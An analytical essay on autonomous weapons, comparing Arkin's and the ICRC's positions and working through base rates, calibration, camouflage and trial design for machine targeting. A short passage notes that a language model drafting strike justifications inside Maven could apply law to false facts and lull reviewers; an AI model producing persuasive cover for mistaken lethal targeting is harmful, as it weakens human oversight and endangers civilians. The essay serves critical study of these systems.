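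The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) raises a problem that better recognition would only partly solve. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where, because the weapon reacts to a generalised target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. A commander would have to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That may be possible for a warship at sea over the next ten minutes, but it is much harder for trucks in a town over the next two days, because some of those trucks will change hands or start carrying refugees.

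### Arkin's answers

Arkin conceded many of the technical points from the start. His 2010 article lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he says that his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and that robots could outperform people "but not soon and not easily". In a 2017 chapter published by UNODA, he put battlefield use of ethical software "a decade or two away", which would mean 2027 to 2037.

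Arkin's main reply is that a robot would not need a person's full moral understanding, but would only have to break the law less often than soldiers do in the same situation. He thinks this is possible under "bounded morality", which means limiting robots to narrow missions where designers can anticipate most of what will happen. Arkin (2015) gives room clearing, fighting snipers and guarding the Korean demilitarised zone as examples. To keep such weapons away from civilians, he would use them in high-intensity wars between states and not against insurgents. He would also deploy them alongside soldiers, with a way for people to override them. He supports a moratorium until research shows whether the benefits are real, and says he would accept a ban if they proved unachievable.

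Arkin also argues against Human Rights Watch by citing its own earlier statement that there is a moral imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities. He argues that a weapon that was better at telling military targets from civilians would create a similar duty.

With these limits, Arkin and the ICRC are closer than their reputations suggest. The ICRC says armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under human supervision. It would allow these uses to continue under strict rules. The remaining disagreement is largely about targeting people. The ICRC (2026) wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly, whereas nearly all of Arkin's examples of suitable missions are against humans. One of them, room clearing, fits poorly with his own standard because houses are likely to contain civilians.

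Actual use may be moving away from both positions. An ICRC official said in August 2026 that autonomous weapons are now in use "in broader environments", which increases the risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than people, because their objection is about how people die. The philosopher Robert Sparrow reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics in *Robots and Respect*. He concludes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

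### Three kinds of accuracy

Calling a weapon "accurate" can mean three things. The weapon may hit the point it was aimed at. The software or a person may correctly recognise an object as, for instance, a truck. Or someone may correctly judge that this particular truck is a lawful target at that moment.

Doing well at one of these is weak evidence of doing well at the others. At Minab, the missiles hit the building the planners had listed, but it was a school. The third judgement was wrong, and greater precision would only have made the missiles more likely to destroy the school. Better aim protects people near a valid target, but not people in a building the attacker has mistaken for one.

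| Published claim | Kind of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Precision-guided weapons spare civilians in cities | Hitting the aim point |
| The Harpy attacks radars that are not in its friendly database (Sharkey) | Recognising an object |
| Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and human analysts 84% (Military Times) | Recognising an object |
| An Air Force program was right about 25% of the time (Military Times) | Recognising an object |
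| Automatic targeting catches less than half of targets in Ukraine (Military Times) | Recognising an object |
| Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time | Judging status, but not whether he was at the address |
| Robots could obey the law better than soldiers (Arkin) | Judging lawfulness, and recognition too |

All the measured figures for autonomous or automatic recognition in this table concern the second kind. Arkin's claim is mainly about the third, and he presents it as a prediction. When he compares autonomous weapons to precision-guided ones, he moves from the first kind to the third. The analogy is weakest there because a guided bomb accurately hits a target that a person has already chosen.

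### What 95 per cent accuracy means on a busy road

A program that recognises targets accurately can still produce a list of mostly wrong targets if real targets are rare. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area, 200 of them military, and the program classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would list 190 military vehicles and 490 civilian ones as targets.

| | Military | Civilian | Total |
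|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as military | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 680 flagged vehicles, 190 (28 per cent) are military. An autonomous weapon that attacked everything it flagged would hit 490 civilian vehicles. A reviewer who rejected 70 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones would reduce that number to 147, but 46 per cent of the strikes would still be wrongful.

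Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because labelling every vehicle civilian would be right 98 per cent of the time. For nine out of ten flagged vehicles to be military, the program could flag only about 21 civilian vehicles along with the 190 military ones. It would need to classify 99.8 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly.

A second sensor would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it were also 95 per cent accurate, and vehicles were flagged only when both sensors agreed, about 180 military and 25 civilian vehicles would be flagged, so 88 per cent of the flags would be right. But some civilian trucks look military to any sensor. If such trucks made up half of the 490 false flags, the second sensor would flag them too. About 257 civilian vehicles would then remain flagged, and only 41 per cent of the flags would be right.

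The result is very different on a battlefield with few civilians. If 9,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the original program would flag 8,550 of them and 50 civilian ones, so more than 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. This is the best argument for the restrictions that Arkin and the ICRC propose. It is also a reason to distrust an accuracy figure from a tank battle when an army wants to use the same weapon in a city.

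A human crew that classified the same 10,000 vehicles with 95 per cent accuracy, and attacked every one it thought was military, would also hit 490 civilian vehicles. But crews rarely examine that many. They usually have some other reason to watch a particular road or truck, such as a report from troops nearby, so a larger share of the vehicles they examine is military. A weapon that searches everything in its area lacks that advantage unless someone restricts where it searches.

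### Recognition tests

In the most widely quoted comparison of software with people, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated in 2026. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

The 40 per cent figure is for errors in recognising objects in images, so it does not mean that 40 per cent of US strikes in Iran hit the wrong target. Planners chose many of the Iranian targets from existing records of fixed sites, and people approved the strikes. The data are also at least two years older than the war, and the software may have changed considerably since. Finally, the 40 per cent probably includes objects that the software missed, and a launcher that nobody notices does not lead to a strike.

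The published accuracy figures omit the number that matters most for wrongful strikes, which is how often the software flags something civilian. In the earlier example with 200 military vehicles, a program that found 60 per cent of them and flagged one civilian vehicle in 1,000 would flag 120 military vehicles and about ten civilian ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be right. If it flagged one civilian vehicle in 20, it would flag about 500 civilian vehicles, and only a fifth of its flags would be right. Either program could accurately be described as finding 60 per cent of military vehicles. A program that misses many tanks but almost never flags a bus may be less effective as a weapon but safer for civilians than one that finds more tanks.

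A 2021 US Air Force test is more troubling for Arkin's argument. An experimental targeting program was accurate about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although it reported 90 per cent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One, according to Military Times. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

Arkin's robot is supposed to hold fire when its confidence in an identification is low. This works only if its confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the identifications it makes at 90 per cent confidence are correct. Suppose an army sets a weapon to fire only at 90 per cent confidence or above. The rule is sound, but a program like the one in the Air Force test would almost always meet the threshold and would be wrong in three attacks out of four.

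The Air Force tested one experimental program five years ago, so the result doesn't show that today's software is as badly calibrated. Better training data could correct the fault in the conditions the data cover, but war often brings others. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. People are badly calibrated too, as the analysts who followed the white Corolla in Kabul were, so an army comparing software with people would need to measure the calibration of both.

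### Ukraine and camouflage

Some of the most relevant experience comes from Ukraine, where the enemy is trying to defeat the software. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. This is one developer's estimate, not a test result, but he sells such systems and has little reason to understate their performance.

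Camouflage mainly causes missed targets, which are not wrongful strikes. It endangers civilians if the force responds by setting the software to accept a weaker resemblance to a target. The software will then detect more military trucks under netting, but it will also mistake more tractors under tarpaulins for targets. An opponent can also make military objects look civilian, or decoys look military. AI systems are particularly prone to failure when opponents try to deceive them, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*.

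Ukrainian drones also use software for terminal guidance. An operator chooses a target, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hit rates for these drones measure the first kind of accuracy. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target.

A higher hit rate does not change the share of wrong targets among those destroyed. Suppose operators send out 100 drones and have misidentified ten of the targets. If 20 per cent of the drones hit, they destroy 18 valid targets and two wrong ones. If guidance raises the rate to 70 per cent, they destroy 63 valid targets and seven wrong ones. In both cases, one in ten of the destroyed targets is wrong. An official could therefore describe the guided drones as more than three times as accurate even though they carry out more wrongful strikes.

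Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk said this was to protect civilians. He is also working to reduce the operator's role, which suggests he was judging present technology. Russia can jam the operator's radio link, so the companies have a strong military incentive to remove the operator. Their decision to keep operators is some evidence that the technology is not yet reliable enough to strike without them.

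### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The question of how far to rely on current AI models also came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer. In May 2026 the two were in a legal battle that began after Anthropic insisted on limits on military use of its technology, Lyngaas reported. Gary Corn, the former Pentagon lawyer, thought the dispute was mainly about how fast to adopt a risky technology. His biggest concern about autonomous systems was whether commanders could predict and control what they do.

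In the Pentagon's public response to such concerns, an official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This identifies who will answer for a wrongful strike, but not how often the software makes one more likely. A company's insistence on limits doesn't measure that either. To judge whether the models are reliable enough, outsiders would need test results from the Pentagon or the company.

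The model's task also matters. Inside Maven, Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times. The drafting concerns the third kind of accuracy. If the record wrongly describes a school as part of a naval base, a model can write a justification that applies the law correctly to false facts, and a well-written one may make a reviewer less likely to question the record. Steering a drone or recognising a tank requires different abilities, so how well a language model drafts would be little evidence of the reliability of an autonomous weapon that used other software.

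### A fair trial against human crews

Arkin claims that machines could outperform people "under comparable circumstances". That condition makes the claim testable in principle, but most of the difficulty in testing it is making the circumstances comparable.

A fair trial would give the crew and the machine the same sensor data, background information and rules about when to fire. If the machine had radar that works through walls and the crew had only grainy video, the trial would compare their sensors rather than their decisions. The testers also need to know what each object really was. They could stage scenes on a range with real vehicles and actors, or use recordings of places that investigators later visited. Military assessments made from the air would be a bad standard because they miss many of the errors the trial is meant to count.

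The mix of test scenes matters as much. Civilian vehicles should be as common as in the war the army expects, and some scenes should contain objects whose status depends on their use, such as the radar on the school roof. A separate team should try to fool both the machine and the people with camouflage and decoys. The machine should also face weather, terrain and equipment that its training data lacked. Human Rights Watch notes that simulations and field tests can only partly show how such systems fail, so testers would have to state the conditions under which their result holds.

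An autonomous weapon may strike hours after someone activates it, so the trial should separately test how it handles changes during that time. For example, a bus carrying soldiers might let them off and pick up schoolchildren.

A fair comparison would test at least three setups: crews without the software, the machine with a reviewer, and the machine alone. Testers would count attacks on wrong targets and failures to attack valid ones. A machine that never fires makes no wrongful strikes, so testers should compare wrongful strikes at settings where each setup hits the same number of valid targets. They would also have to decide which crews to use, because beating tired, poorly trained troops would not show that a machine is better than a well-trained force.

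The trial would have to be large. If crews attacked the wrong target in 5 per cent of attacks and the machine in 2.5 per cent, testers would need about 900 attacks from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, they would need about 4,700 each. At five minutes per decision, 4,700 attacks would take crews nearly 400 hours, not counting the scenes in which they correctly hold fire. That would be expensive, but a large armed force could easily afford it.

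Even if people and autonomous weapons had the same average error rate, they could differ in an important way, because identical weapons could all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 crews makes one wrongful strike in every 100 attacks, at unrelated times. 100 identical weapons could have the same error rate but make all their mistakes on one day, because a charity has repainted its trucks in a colour that the software associates with the enemy. Sharkey warns that a machine can go wrong "in a way that no human ever would". Testers could look for such failures by changing one feature of a scene at a time, but they could never try every change.

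Speed would be easier to demonstrate than accuracy, and armies have an interest in demonstrating it. British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A figure like that doesn't measure whether the targets were right.

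An army could begin with a less dangerous weapon that Arkin also proposes, in which software can only call off an attack. A person would choose the target, as now, and a cruise missile with a camera would break off if its software detected, for example, a playground. Images of the Minab school showed one. If the software failed to recognise it, the missile would strike as it does today, so the main danger to civilians would be that planners checked targets less carefully because they expected the software to catch their errors. A trial would also have to measure how often the missile broke off valid attacks, and how soon opponents learned to disguise military sites, for example by painting sports markings on barracks roofs.
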